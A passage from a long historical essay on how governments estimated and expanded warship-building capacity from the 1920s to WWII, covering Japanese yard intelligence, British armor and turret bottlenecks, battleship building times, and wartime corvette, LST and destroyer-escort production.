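A yearly average also does not show the delay before the first ship. In this example, a country that began with empty slips would finish no ships for three years, even if it had ten slips. More slips would increase the number of ships finished after that, but would not shorten the breakout time.

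### Checking the attaché's figures

The attaché's building times alone do not explain his tonnages. He estimated that Nagasaki could build 100,000 tons a year. Suppose it built a 35,000-ton battleship on its longest slip and a 10,000-ton cruiser on each of the other five, although the shortest was much too small for one. The yard would produce about 31,700 tons a year if every ship stayed on its slip until it was complete, and about 63,300 if every ship left halfway through its building time.

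The figure for Fujinagata, 40,000 tons a year, is harder to explain. Two of the yard's six slips were only 184 feet long, far too short for a destroyer. To reach that figure, each of the other four would have had to launch a 2,000-ton destroyer about every ten weeks. The Manawatu Standard's newspaper report *Naval Building* (1937) listed fourteen destroyers under construction in all Japanese yards in July 1937 and put the whole Japanese fleet at 745,604 tons. By the attaché's figures, eight yards could have built another fleet of that size in about a year and a half.

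He was estimating a maximum, which a yard would reach only if the navy filled every slip and the guns, armor and engines arrived on time, so low output in peacetime does not prove him wrong. He may also have considered more than slips. Most of Uraga's slips were about as long as Uchida's, but he credited Uraga with nearly three times as much tonnage per slip. Uraga had two drydocks more than 450 feet long and had built destroyers for the navy, while Uchida's docks were very small.

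Some of this capacity was already in naval use. Naval orders accounted for an important part of the Japanese shipbuilding industry's growth in the early and mid-1930s, according to *Towards the Dismantling of Japan's Military Industrial Complex*. A government that added the attaché's total to the warships Japan was already building would have counted some slips twice.

The battleship *Yamato* took over a year longer to build than the three years the attaché assumed. The navy yard at Kure laid the ship's keel on November 4, 1937, and launched it on August 8, 1940, according to WW2DB's *Kure file photo*. It entered service in December 1941, 49 months after the keel-laying. But *Yamato* displaced 64,000 tons, so Kure averaged about 15,700 tons a year on this one ship, compared with 11,700 for a 35,000-ton ship built in three years. An estimate could therefore be too low in tons even though it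 was too optimistic about time.

In 1942 American air planners estimated each navy yard's share of total building capacity instead of its tonnage. *Requirements for Air Ascendancy* gave Kure 28 percent, Yokosuka 26.2 percent and Sasebo 19.3 percent. The planners were ranking targets for bombers, so they needed to know only which yards mattered most, and an error that inflated every yard equally would not have changed the ranking. But they gave Port Arthur 7.5 percent, although the attaché had reported five years earlier that it did only repairs. Either the yard had begun building ships in the meantime or one of the estimates was wrong.

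### How Britain and the United States planned for themselves

Governments had much better access to their own shipyards, but for years the British government did not make full use of it. The Principal Supply Officers' Committee, created in 1924, was responsible for planning how industry would supply the armed forces in a war. It became part of the Committee of Imperial Defence in 1927. Miller describes how the Principal Supply Officers' Committee worked.

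The committee worked backward from a possible war to the factories needed to supply it. The heads of the army, navy and air force decided what kind of war to prepare for, where it might be fought and how soon. The supply officers then estimated the materials and equipment it would require, and looked for firms that could make them. An item that only one or two firms could make was a bottleneck. A subcommittee under the Admiralty's chief engineer did this for both warships and merchant ships. Its calculations included guns, armor, engines and mountings as well as slips, which made the method more useful than the attaché's. This work produced the 1933 survey that found only one maker of heavy turrets.

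The committee's information was poor at first. In March 1929, five years after it was set up, the committee produced its first estimate of the materials the country would need in a war. This "Rough Estimate" covered only the largest shipyards and stated that the capacity of many smaller firms was unknown.

Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 gave the planners more to do. By 1935 they had records of how firms were organized, how they made their products and who supplied them. The planners had also extended their work from large shipyards to smaller ones, and to makers of cars, chemicals and electrical equipment.

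In late 1933 the government recruited three industrialists as secret advisers to the planners: Lord Weir, Sir James Lithgow and Sir Arthur Balfour (the Sheffield steelmaker, not the former Prime Minister). They knew the industry far better than most officials, but they also had a stake in it. Lithgow advised on spare capacity for war while chairing National Shipbuilders Security, which was closing yards. Miller thinks the advice was honest, but argues that Weir and others also used what they learned to expand their own businesses cheaply.

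Critics have dismissed the Committee of Imperial Defence as a talking shop because its various bodies met almost six hundred times in 1928 alone. The supply officers admitted in 1933 that changes in technology and production quickly made their work out of date. Miller defends them because they identified the bottlenecks, and he faults the cabinet for not acting on their advice soon enough. The planners could identify a shortage of turrets, but ending it required money and orders. Miller argues that the cabinet's delay made British warships cost more and take longer to build than necessary.

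In the United States, the army and navy set up a joint Munitions Board in 1922. Planners surveyed factories and assigned each one's wartime output to one service or the other, so that the two would not compete for plants, as they had in 1917. In the 1930s planners wrote successive versions of an Industrial Mobilization Plan. The army took the lead because it would have to equip millions of new soldiers. The navy was less interested because it had its own yards, dealt directly with its suppliers and expected to begin a war with the ships it already had.

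In July 1940, Congress authorized a fleet large enough for both the Atlantic and the Pacific. The navy could now pay for new shipbuilding capacity as well as ships. According to a history in the Navy Department Library, the Bureau of Ships transferred more than $250 million of its shipbuilding money to the navy's construction bureau between July 1940 and December 1941, for work at the navy yards. Congress gave the construction bureau only about $33 million directly for this purpose, including $10 million for an annex to the New York Navy Yard at Bayonne, New Jersey. An outside estimate of American capacity based on the slips that existed in early 1940 would soon have been too low.

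### Naval features in Japanese merchant ships

American officials in Japan also studied merchant ships, which were easier to inspect than warships. McClintock, the vice consul at Kobe, wrote a report on them in August 1934 and a supplement later that year. The supplement, *The Strategical Value of Japan's New Merchant Fleet*, described an extra subsidy he had not known about. The Japanese government was already paying owners to replace old ships under its 1932 scheme, and the navy had offered them another 5 yen per gross ton if the new ships met its requirements for speed, range, tank capacity and gun mountings.

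McClintock had learned this in confidence from a Kobe shipowner and from Lloyd's principal surveyor for the Far East. He checked what he could by going aboard ships. On several of Nippon Yusen Kaisha's 18-knot freighters, he found positions for two guns, one on each side of the superstructure. An American admiral had reportedly said that a Mitsui freighter, *Azumasan Maru*, had gun mountings too. McClintock inspected an identical sister ship and found none. He believed Mitsui had refused the navy's money to avoid being obliged to it.

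He thought the press paid too much attention to guns. American owners had also built subsidized ships with gun positions, and any dock foreman in an American port could check the Japanese ships, since they traded there. Speed and capacity mattered more, because they let the ships carry troops or supply a fleet far from home. The Mitsui ships could do this as well as the others. By this reasoning, a merchant ship could have considerable naval value without any visible military feature.

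His forecast of future building was less accurate. In August he had thought it almost certain that parliament would approve a plan to subsidize 500,000 gross tons over five years. The Finance Ministry then rejected the plan because it could not find the money, and the draft budget for the next year covered only 50,000 tons. McClintock still expected the large shipping lines to build fast ships, because they wanted them for trade and would have ordered them without the subsidy.

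### What the attachés missed

The warship yards were becoming much harder to visit. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* (Pyke 2016), a study of American intelligence on Japan between the wars, describes visits to the Sasebo navy yard. In 1930 a Japanese officer told the American attaché the pitch of a new destroyer's propellers. The last open visit was in February 1931. Five years later the attaché complained that his hosts had given him "no information of any value", and in May 1937 they refused to let him see the slips or drydocks at all. The US Navy's only photographs of the base were three views of the harbor from 1908. The attaché's capacity report dates from around the time of the 1937 refusal. Slips seldom moved or changed length, so he could still use measurements from earlier years.

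A planner could not treat a ship's design the way he treated a yard's capacity. The Japanese navy settled the design of the *Yamato* class in July 1936, with nine 18.1-inch guns, the largest ever fitted to a warship. The Americans had relied on Japan's published naval budgets, which were nearly always truthful, but the Japanese navy hid part of the cost of these ships by budgeting for destroyers that did not exist. At Kure it put up fences and covered the harbor-side windows of passing trains. At Nagasaki, where Mitsubishi built the second ship, *Musashi*, workers hung large curtains around the slip and built a warehouse to block the view from the American consulate.

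The 1936 estimate below comes from a State Department telegram, and Pyke gives the others.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Displacement (tons) | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Foreign attachés in Tokyo | Possibly 50,000 | Larger than 14-inch |
| January 1938 | American attaché | Not much above 35,000 | 16-inch |
| January 1938 | Most foreign attachés | Well above 35,000 | 16-inch |
| October 1939 | American attaché | 40,000 to 43,000 | Twelve 16-inch |
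| December 1944 | US naval intelligence | 45,000 | Nine 16-inch |
| | Actual ship | 64,000 | Nine 18.1-inch |

The attachés estimated more accurately in 1936, before Kure had laid *Yamato*'s keel, than American naval intelligence did in 1944, when the ship had been in service for three years. American analysts expected Japan to choose 16-inch guns because the US Navy had. One American writer claimed that a turret for several 18-inch guns was technically impossible.

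The yard at Nagasaki was a better clue. In January 1939 the British assistant naval attaché saw welding lights through the screens and used them to estimate that the hull was more than 720 feet long. It was 839 feet. But he also learned that Mitsubishi had recently lengthened and strengthened the slip, and concluded correctly that the ship was unusually large and heavy. Even slip measurements could go out of date within two years. The American report of 1937 had listed the yard's longest slip at 806 feet, 33 feet shorter than the ship that Mitsubishi built there.

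British intelligence also misjudged the size of German battleships. Germany declared *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, and the Admiralty largely accepted the figure, but the ship's standard displacement was more than 41,000 tons. Counting German slips would not have exposed the error, since a slip that could hold a 35,000-ton battleship could often hold a somewhat larger one.

The US Navy dismissed a correct report from the attaché about Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers. Japan had announced these ships as 8,500-ton light cruisers with 6.1-inch guns, within the London treaty's limits. The Japanese navy had secretly required a design that could take 8-inch guns instead if Japan left the treaties. During trials in 1935 welds failed and the hull distorted, so foreign observers thought the ships barely seaworthy. Japanese yards then rebuilt them as heavy cruisers of almost 13,000 tons. In April 1940 the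 attaché reported that they now carried ten 8-inch guns, but the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance decided that the design could not bear the weight. The Americans learned the truth from photographs of one of the cruisers burning after the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Japan had acquired four more heavy cruisers without laying a new keel, so anyone watching only the building slips would have missed the increase.

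Observers also reported ships that Japan had not designed. Several reports that the Americans considered reliable described Japanese cruisers of about 17,000 tons with 11-inch guns, and a British report on the Yokosuka dockyard included a sketch. According to Pyke, the United States ordered six large cruisers to counter the reported ships, and Japan ordered large cruisers in reply but never laid any down.

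### Why industry was easier to judge than technology

Pyke concludes that American assessments of Japanese industry were highly accurate, while those of ships and tactics were mediocre. Earlier historians blamed racism for the mistakes. Pyke finds plenty of prejudice in the reports but thinks secrecy did more harm, because analysts relied on their assumptions when they had little evidence.

They had far more evidence about industry. The attaché worked with the American commercial attaché and used reports from consulates, newspapers and debates in the Japanese parliament. His office followed orders for merchant ships, launchings and the supply of steel. Japanese officials discussed shortages openly, and in 1937 the attaché forwarded a lecture in which a naval engineer called the fuel problem "truly a serious one". Japan bought 80 to 90 percent of its oil from the United States, so the Americans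 could learn a good deal about Japan's dependence from their own exports.

Evidence about weapons came from fewer places, and the Japanese navy controlled most of them. In March 1937 the staff of Japan's main torpedo school told the American attaché that a torpedo wider than 21 inches would be too cumbersome for a destroyer. Japanese destroyers had carried 24-inch torpedoes since the 1920s. The Americans believed the answer because it matched their own practice, and US naval intelligence did not accept until April 1943 that the larger torpedo existed. The Americans assessed Japan's older battleships more accurately, partly because both navies used them in similar ways.

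The war supported the main industrial judgment, that Japan could not outproduce the United States in a long war. The historian H. P. Willmott, whom Pyke cites, calculated that even if Japan had sunk every major American warship at the start, lost none of its own and completed its whole building program, the United States would still have had the larger fleet by mid-1944.

That was a fairly easy test, because the gap between the two countries was so large. The attaché could have overstated the capacity of Japanese yards by a factor of three without changing the conclusion. A government worried about breakout needed to know more precisely whether Japan could finish two or three extra battleships in the next few years, and how powerful they would be. For that purpose, a threefold error in a yard's capacity was serious, and so was underestimating each ship by 20,000 tons.

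## Building heavy warships after the limits ended, 1936–1941

The long pause in battleship building ended on December 31, 1936, and Britain began two battleships the next day. The United States and Japan each began one before the end of 1937. Germany had already started four under a separate agreement with Britain, which allowed it a surface fleet 35 percent the size of Britain's.

| Battleship | Country | Keel laid | Launched | Entered service | Months from keel to service |
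|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bismarck* | Germany | July 1936 | February 1939 | August 1940 | 50 |
| *King George V* | Britain | January 1937 | February 1939 | December 1940 | 47 |
| *Howe* | Britain | June 1937 | April 1940 | August 1942 | 63 |
| *North Carolina* | United States | October 1937 | June 1940 | April 1941 | 41 |
| *Yamato* | Japan | November 1937 | August 1940 | December 1941 | 49 |
| *Musashi* | Japan | March 1938 | November 1940 | August 1942 | 52 |
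| *Iowa* | United States | June 1940 | August 1942 | February 1943 | 32 |

Governments placed the orders some months before the yards laid the keels. Britain ordered *King George V* in July 1936, and the United States ordered *Iowa* a year before the yard laid her keel. These ships took from about three and a half years to a little over five, counting from the order.

*King George V* and *Iowa* each spent about 26 months on the slip. After launching, *Iowa* needed only six more months, while *King George V*, the smaller ship, needed 22. The British yard could produce a hull as quickly as the American one but had to wait much longer for the components that went into it.

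### British armor, mountings and men

The Admiralty wanted a fleet that could face Japan and Germany at once, with twenty capital ships by 1942, up from fifteen in 1934. The cabinet never agreed to pay for the whole fleet. In 1937 Britain laid down five battleships of the *King George V* class, one in each of the five private yards that could still build a capital ship.

Supply planners had warned in 1933 that armor and gun mountings would be scarce. According to *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of the official history of British war production, British firms could make up to 60,000 tons of armor a year in 1918, but their capacity fell to about 3,500 tons after the Washington treaty left them with few orders. The Admiralty paid for new plant to make another 18,000 tons, but the program of 1935 required about 22,000 tons in 1936 and 42,000 in 1939.

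The Admiralty therefore paid for further extensions in 1936 and 1938. It also bought more than 12,500 tons of armor from Czechoslovakia, 10,000 of which had arrived when war broke out. The steel firms were reluctant to invest their own money. Sir James Lithgow, who by then controlled Beardmore, expected its new plant to have little commercial value by 1940. According to Miller, Lithgow turned down an interest-free loan and demanded that the government pay the full cost.

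Gun mountings caused longer delays. The Admiralty needed 5,325 tons of them in 1936 and expected to need more than 11,000 tons in 1939. By early 1938 deliveries were at least three months late, mainly because skilled workers were scarce. A yard had to install a battleship's last turret about a year before completion, so a late mounting delayed much of the remaining work. In October 1937 Sir Reginald Henderson, the Controller of the Navy, told the planners that extra slips would not help. For the next three years, the navy could not fully arm the ships in its war plans.

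In the end, the Admiralty rescheduled its whole building program to match the supply of mountings. This eased the other shortages, because yards that were waiting for mountings used less armor and fewer heavy guns each year. By the spring of 1939 Britain had enough of both. The armor mills had spare capacity that year because the mountings were late, but an outside observer might have taken it as a sign that Britain could build battleships faster.

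Fire-control equipment was nearly as serious a problem. The most suitable civilian firms made accounting and tabulating machines, but they were busy with commercial orders, and the government did not want to interfere. The Admiralty found other firms and relied more on subcontractors. Between 1936 and 1939 the number of suppliers rose from four to twenty-eight, and their capacity grew ninefold. Even so, in mid-1939 the Admiralty expected to receive only about 35 percent of the main anti-aircraft control equipment that its cruisers and battleships needed.

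The shipyards also needed workers more than berths. The official history puts the shipbuilding workforce at about 100,000 in 1935 and 140,000 in 1939. (Ohta's figure of 42,000 shipyard jobs in 1935 must use a narrower definition.) In July 1937 a committee of shipbuilders and officials reported that merchant yards still had plenty of empty berths but too few men to use them. It advised against reopening the yards that National Shipbuilders Security had closed, because any spare workers would be more useful in yards already running. Lithgow, who had chaired that company, sat on the committee, but the official history also concludes that labor was the real problem.

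The cabinet caused some of the delay by insisting until 1938 that rearmament should not disrupt normal trade. The warship yards therefore kept taking orders for merchant ships, which spread their workers more thinly. When the Admiralty asked for more ships, the Chancellor of the Exchequer answered that industry could not build them anyway. The official history disputes this argument on the grounds that the limits of industry seemed fixed in 1935 only because the government was not yet concerned with war, and that the government overrode them in 1939 and 1940. This objection is fair for labor in general, which the government could have moved from other work, but less convincing for turrets, because workers needed years to learn to make them.

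### Old turrets for a new battleship

Britain's next battleships, the *Lion* class, were to displace about 40,000 tons and carry nine 16-inch guns. The Admiralty ordered two in February 1939 and two more in August, but did not expect the first before 1943. Ordering more would not have enlarged the fleet any sooner. Gunmakers assembled heavy turrets in deep pits, and according to Naval Gazing, a naval history website, Britain had only enough pits for about two ships a year.

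The Admiralty's designers proposed to avoid the pits by reusing old turrets. The navy still had four 15-inch mountings from *Courageous* and *Glorious*, two First World War ships it had converted to aircraft carriers. A new hull with these mountings would give Britain an extra battleship without taking turrets from the *Lion* class. The designers hoped the navy could order the ship, later named *Vanguard*, in August 1940 and receive it in early 1944.

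*Vanguard* took far longer than that. John Brown laid the keel in October 1941, using steel the Admiralty had bought for *Lion* before it stopped building that ship in May 1940. Designers made further changes after Japanese aircraft sank *Prince of Wales*, a *King George V*-class ship, that December. The navy also needed the workers for other ships. The yard launched *Vanguard* in late 1944 and completed it in 1946, after the war. Having the turrets in storage removed only one cause of delay, and even the original plan allowed three and a half years from order to delivery.

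### Docks for the *Yamato* class

Japan had to enlarge its shipbuilding plant before it could build *Yamato* and *Musashi*. To build *Yamato* in a drydock at the Kure navy yard, the navy deepened the dock by about a meter and strengthened the cranes above it. For *Musashi*, Mitsubishi enlarged the slip at Nagasaki, expanded the workshops and added floating cranes. The navy built a new dock at Yokosuka for a third ship, *Shinano*, and laid its keel there in May 1940.

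Slips and docks therefore limited Japan more than Britain, since very few could hold a ship of this size. But each ship occupied one for only part of its building time. Kure began a fourth ship of the class in November 1940, three months after launching *Yamato* and a year before *Yamato* entered service.

Gun mountings were again a specialized product with a single source, Kure, which made the turrets for the whole class. Each turret weighed about 2,500 tons, as much as a large destroyer. The navy had to build a special transport ship, *Kashino*, to carry the guns and turret parts from Kure to Nagasaki. *Kashino* entered service in July 1940, four months before Mitsubishi launched *Musashi*.

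Japan finished only two of the four ships as battleships. It turned the third, *Shinano*, into an aircraft carrier after the Battle of Midway, and had stopped work on the fourth around the start of the Pacific war. Before that war, the American magazine Time reported in *STRATEGY* that Japan had eight battleships under construction and would commission four in 1942 and four in 1943. Japan commissioned one in 1942 and none in 1943.

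### Germany's Plan Z

In January 1939 Adolf Hitler approved the navy's Plan Z, a program for a fleet that could challenge Britain, and gave it priority over the army and air force. The plan included ten battleships, four of which Germany had already built or begun. The other six would displace more than 50,000 tons each and carry 16-inch guns, and Hitler wanted them by 1944. In April he renounced the naval agreement with Britain.

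Germany had only four yards with slips large enough for these ships. *Bismarck* and its sister *Tirpitz*, which were a fifth smaller, had each taken about 50 months to build. Six of the new ships could be ready by 1944 only if the yards started nearly all of them quickly and nothing went wrong. Krupp would also have to supply 24 heavy turrets, compared with eight for *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* together.

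Steel and labor were just as scarce. By 1939 Germany had almost no unemployment, and the army, the air force and the export industries were competing for the same steel and skilled workers. Giving the navy priority did not increase the supply of either, so building its ships would have meant fewer tanks, aircraft or exports. Fuel would have been a problem even if the yards had finished on time. The navy expected to need about 8 million tons of oil a year by the late 1940s, more than Germany had used in 1938.

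Germany went to war seven months after Hitler approved Plan Z. Yards had laid the keels of two of the new battleships that summer, but the navy soon canceled them to build submarines. The aircraft carrier *Graf Zeppelin*, launched in December 1938, never entered service. The plan therefore does not show how fast Germany could have built such a fleet, but its schedule was very optimistic compared with how long Germany took to build the ships it did complete.

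### The American programs of 1938 and 1940

The United States began by catching up with its treaty limits. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1966), it had about 1,039,000 tons of warships at the end of 1933, not far below the 1,186,000 tons the treaties allowed. But nearly a third of its tonnage was old enough to be replaced under the treaties, so the Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 served mainly to replace old ships.

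Congress exceeded the treaty level in May 1938 by raising authorized tonnage about 20 percent. The *Naval Expansion Act* of June 14, 1940, passed as Germany was defeating France, added 167,000 tons, mostly carriers and cruisers. Five weeks later, the *Naval Expansion Act* of July 19, 1940, usually called the Two-Ocean Navy Act, added 1,325,000 tons, more than the treaties had allowed for the entire fleet.

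| Type of ship | Treaty maximum (tons) | Added in July 1940 (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 385,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 200,000 |
| Cruisers | 323,500 | 420,000 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 250,000 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 70,000 |

Admiral Ernest King, the wartime head of the US Navy, explained the decision in a 1944 report that appears in GG Archives' *The Wartime Navy*. The United States had to consider that Germany might conquer Britain and that the Royal Navy would then lose its home bases and shipyards. Admiral Harold Stark, who led the navy in 1940, had asked Congress for about 200 more warships and expected construction to take five to seven years.

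The ships that Congress had authorized earlier joined the fleet first. Time's *NAVY*, an article from the summer of 1940, listed six battleships due in 1943 and two in 1944, with three aircraft carriers due in 1944 and another in 1945. The yards finished ahead of this schedule, and the navy commissioned four battleships in 1942, two in 1943 and two in 1944. *Essex*, the first of a new class of large carriers, entered service on the last day of 1942, and six more followed in 1943.

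The carrier *Essex* entered service twenty months after her keel was laid and less than three years after she was ordered. Carriers had no heavy turrets and much less side armor than battleships, and those were the two slowest items to make. The war also gave carriers high priority. The usual delay of three to five years therefore applied to battleships, not to all large warships.

The United States also completed battleships faster than Britain did. Naval Gazing suggests, as a guess, that turrets caused the United States less trouble because they were made in government factories, which could stay open without orders. The short fitting-out time of *Iowa* is consistent with this.

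None of the battleships authorized in July 1940 was finished. The five largest, the *Montana* class, were too big for the existing slips and needed new building docks, and the navy canceled them in 1943 before laying any keels. Building space was a constraint for these ships, as it was for the *Yamato* class, but for battleships of ordinary size, equipment and workers were usually scarcer than building space.

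### Japan's forecast for 1942 to 1944

Japanese naval planners followed the American program closely. *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, a postwar account of their work, explains how they compared the two fleets. In late 1941 Japan had about 70 percent of the American tonnage, or 75 percent counting only ships fit for action. The planners expected this ratio to fall every year.

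| Year | Japanese fleet as a percentage of the American |
|---|---|
| Late 1941 | 70 |
| 1942 | 65 |
| 1943 | 50 |
| 1944 | 30 or less |

Japan's existing plan would add 130,000 tons of warships a year. The planners thought 200,000 tons would be difficult, and 300,000 the most Japan could build if it put its national resources into shipbuilding. They estimated American capacity at well over three times Japan's, and at five or six times if the United States also converted merchant ships and mass-produced warships. The Japanese figure already included converted merchant ships.

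The planners counted over 1.9 million tons of American warships being built or planned in late 1941, about six times the Japanese total of just under 320,000. Japan's relative strength was therefore certain to fall as the yards delivered these ships. The planners expected an even wider gap in aircraft, forecasting that in 1943 the Japanese navy would receive 8,000 planes and the American army and navy 85,000.

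Japanese officers wrote this account after the defeat, so they had reason to make the navy look farsighted. But at the time, its leaders also spoke about the American buildup. In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, delivered before the Emperor on September 6, 1941, Nagano warned that "wasting time now can prove disastrous for the Empire." The United States had cut off Japan's oil that summer, and he explained that the navy was using up its reserves. He added that American preparations were advancing so fast that Japan would find it difficult to oppose them by the second half of 1942.

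Nagano said that Japan had a good chance in an early battle between the main fleets, but that the United States would probably then turn to a long war and rely on its industry. Japan could neither invade the United States nor break its will to fight. He planned to seize oil and other resources in Southeast Asia quickly and hold a strong defensive position there. On November 1, Shimada Shigetaro, the navy minister, similarly told the government that the navy would do well at first but could not be confident if the war lasted into a third year.

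A serious weakness in the argument for attacking early was that Japan could not reach the American shipyards. War in 1941 would let Japan fight while the fleets were still fairly close in size, but the new American ships would arrive anyway. An early attack could succeed only if the United States agreed to a settlement before most of them were ready, or if Japan's new defenses inflicted heavier losses than the Americans would accept.

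### Why Japan compromised in 1921 but attacked in 1941

The United States could outbuild Japan by a wide margin in both 1921 and 1941, so capacity alone does not explain the different outcomes. In 1921 the United States offered to stop building if Japan accepted the treaty. Japan's leaders feared a race they would lose, and they could prevent it by settling for 60 percent instead of 70. By 1941 Congress had authorized the ships, largely because of Germany, and the United States had made no comparable offer to cancel them.

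Some of the American battleships that counted in the 1921 talks were more than 80 percent complete, so Japan could gain little by acting before they were ready. In 1941, by contrast, most of the new American tonnage was still years away. Japan briefly had about the 70 percent of American naval strength it had asked for in 1921, although the earlier figure covered only capital ships. The delay between order and delivery gave Japan a reason to attack before the new fleet arrived. If the United States had ordered the same ships in 1936 or 1937, many would have been in service by the end of 1941.

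American shipbuilding was still not a sufficient reason for war. Japan did not attack in the first year after the Two-Ocean Navy Act, although its planners could already see that it would fall behind. The oil embargo of 1941 then made waiting much more damaging to Japan. The United States also wanted Japan to withdraw from China, where the Japanese army had been fighting since 1937, and the army refused. Germany's victories had left British and Dutch territories in Asia weakly defended. In 1921 Kato had been able to overrule the officers who opposed the treaty, but by 1941 military officers dominated the meetings at which Japan decided on war.

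The forecast probably influenced when Japan attacked more than whether it attacked. On November 5 General Sugiyama Hajime, the chief of the army staff, listed the reasons for starting in early December. The first was that Japan could not keep pace with the United States in an arms race, especially in aircraft. He also mentioned the growing defenses of the Philippines, closer cooperation among Japan's enemies, the risk of a second war in the north if Japan waited until spring, and the weather.

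## Merchant yards in the Second World War

From 1939, navies that could not wait years for heavy warships converted merchant ships and ordered simpler warships from merchant yards, both on a large scale. The more of a normal warship's equipment the designers left out, the sooner the ships generally arrived.

### Liners as cruisers again

In late August 1939, a few days before the war, the Admiralty began taking over passenger liners to use as patrol ships and convoy escorts. WLB Stuttgart's *Royal Navy Hilfskreuzer*, a German state library's list of these armed merchant cruisers, includes 57 in the British and Commonwealth navies. Among the 26 with complete dates, conversion typically took about six and a half weeks, ranging from 20 days for *Rawalpindi* in London to ten weeks. All 26 conversions took longer than *Otranto*'s in 1914, but ports from Glasgow to Bombay and Sydney worked at the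 same time, and more than fifty liners were ready by mid-January 1940.

Converting liners into warships had changed little since 1914. *LUXURY LINER*, an October 1939 newspaper report from the National Library of New Zealand, describes a 15,000-ton ship with magazines in its cargo holds and shell racks on the deck where passengers had played quoits. According to Navypedia's *WWII armed merchant cruisers*, most of the liners carried eight 6-inch guns. The Washington treaty had let owners stiffen their decks for guns of that size. Most of the ships could reach 15 to 19 knots. Workers also packed the spaces between decks with empty oil barrels to keep a damaged ship afloat. The barrels helped, since German submarines needed five torpedoes to sink *Forfar*, six for *Salopian* and seven for *Patroclus*.

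The liners did badly against real warships. Two German battleships sank *Rawalpindi* in November 1939, two months after it entered service. A year later *Jervis Bay* was a convoy's only escort when the German cruiser *Admiral Scheer* attacked. *Jervis Bay* had seven 6-inch guns, and *Scheer* had armor and 11-inch guns. The liner's captain ordered the convoy to scatter and steered toward the enemy. His ship was lost, but 31 of the convoy's 37 ships escaped, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *The 'Jervis Bay' action, 5 November 1940*. In April 1941 *Voltaire* lost a fight with the German raider *Thor*, also a converted merchant ship.

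One armed merchant ship did sink a purpose-built cruiser. In November 1941 the disguised German raider *Kormoran* let the Australian cruiser *Sydney* come close, then opened fire. *Kormoran* was also lost in the battle. Langenberg, in Warfare History Network, notes that such raiders lacked a warship's backup fire-fighting and damage-control systems.

These battles mostly supported Admiral Jellicoe's argument at Geneva in 1927 that an armed liner was no match for a cruiser. But the Americans were also right that liners could add to British strength, because for two years the liners did patrol and escort work for which Britain had too few cruisers.

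Fifteen of the liners were lost by April 1942. Submarines sank ten, surface ships three and aircraft one, and fire destroyed the other. By then the Admiralty had decided that ships so large were more useful for carrying troops, and 27 of the survivors became troopships. According to P&O Heritage's *on his majestys service*, from the archive of a company that owned several of the liners, the navy phased the liners out as it received frigates and corvettes. Merchant yards could build these small escorts.

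### Corvettes from a whale-catcher

Before the war the Admiralty wanted a cheap anti-submarine ship for the British coast. Converting a commercial trawler would take four weeks and cost £35,000, while building a naval trawler would take four months and cost £57,000. Neither could exceed about 12 knots. Smith's Dock, a Teesside firm that specialized in fishing and whaling vessels, offered a larger version of *Southern Pride*, a whale-catcher it had designed to make 16 knots. The Admiralty accepted, and the ships became the Flower class.

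A corvette displaced about 950 tons, a tenth as much as the cruiser *Southampton*. It had one propeller, a four-cylinder steam engine of 2,750 horsepower, a single 4-inch gun and depth charges. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Flower-class Corvettes* describes the design as inexpensive and easy to produce. Such a ship would not have counted toward a navy's tonnage under the London treaty of 1930, because it was too slow and too lightly armed.

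Smith's Dock laid down the first, *Gladiolus*, in October 1939 and completed it less than six months later, in April 1940. Canada is a better test, because before the war its yards had never built a steel warship longer than 30 meters. They could not build destroyers, and British yards were too busy to build them for Canada. Canadian yards began their corvettes early in 1940 and had delivered fourteen by the end of the year. Several of the builders were on the Great Lakes, but a 62-meter corvette could reach the sea through the canal locks, which limited ships to 82 meters.

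The number of Flower-class corvettes built depends on which ships are counted. Sandefjordshistorie, a website on the history of a Norwegian whaling town, gives 294 in *DS/HVB HMS SOUTHERN PRIDE (K 249)*. The Canadian Encyclopedia gives 368, of which Canada built 122, but its total includes 60 Australian ships of another design.

The navies soon needed the corvettes to do work they were not designed for. After Germany captured the French Atlantic ports in 1940, its submarines could easily reach the open ocean, and the corvettes had to follow. They rolled heavily, and waves flooded the open deck in front of the bridge. The early ships had a range of 3,500 nautical miles. The Canadian ones also lacked gyrocompasses, which made their attacks on submerged submarines less accurate. Yards later enclosed the deck and fitted better boilers, which left room for more fuel and doubled the range. During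 the war, Canadian corvettes helped sink or capture fourteen submarines, and ten corvettes were lost.

### Landing ships and destroyer escorts

The United States had many firms that could cut and weld steel but had never built a ship. The navy had some of them build the tank landing ship, or LST, which could run up on a beach and unload tanks through doors in its bow. It was 328 feet long, with a flat bottom and a simple hull shape. Its two diesel engines were a type made for locomotives, and its top speed was about 12 knots.

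The first British tank landing ships (LSTs) were converted oil tankers that had been built to cross a shallow sandbar in Venezuela. The American version was a new design, sketched by a navy designer in November 1941. The first keel was laid in June 1942, and 23 ships were in service by the end of the year. The coastal yards were full, so the navy had bridge builders and other steel firms set up yards along the Ohio and Illinois rivers. These inland yards built about 670 of the 1,051 LSTs. One at Evansville, Indiana, on a site that had no shipyard before 1942, built 167. Crews took the ships down the Mississippi to New Orleans. The time from keel laying to delivery fell to about four months in 1943 and two by the end of the war.

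Destroyer escorts were harder to build. Like corvettes, they hunted submarines, but they were larger and faster, with better sensors and either three 3-inch guns or two 5-inch guns. They made 20 to 24 knots on 6,000 to 12,000 horsepower, compared with about 36 knots on 60,000 horsepower for a destroyer of the time, so they did not need a destroyer's large turbines.

Engines were the main bottleneck. Turbines ran too fast to drive a propeller directly, and few factories could cut the large, precise gears needed to slow them down. The navy therefore used several power plants. Some ships had diesel engines, and others had turbines that generated electricity for motors on the propeller shafts. The first class received only half the diesels its designers had planned, so it could make only about 20 knots. In 1942 the navy also gave priority to landing craft, which competed for the same engines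 and yards.

President Roosevelt approved the first fifty destroyer escorts in August 1941, but none entered service until January 1943. After that, production was fast, and American yards eventually completed 563. Construction contractors set up one of the builders, Brown Shipbuilding in Houston, during the war. One of Brown's early ships, *Stewart*, took ten and a half months from keel laying to commissioning in 1942–43. *Samuel B. Roberts*, which Brown began in December 1943, took less than five.

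### Fifty carriers from one yard

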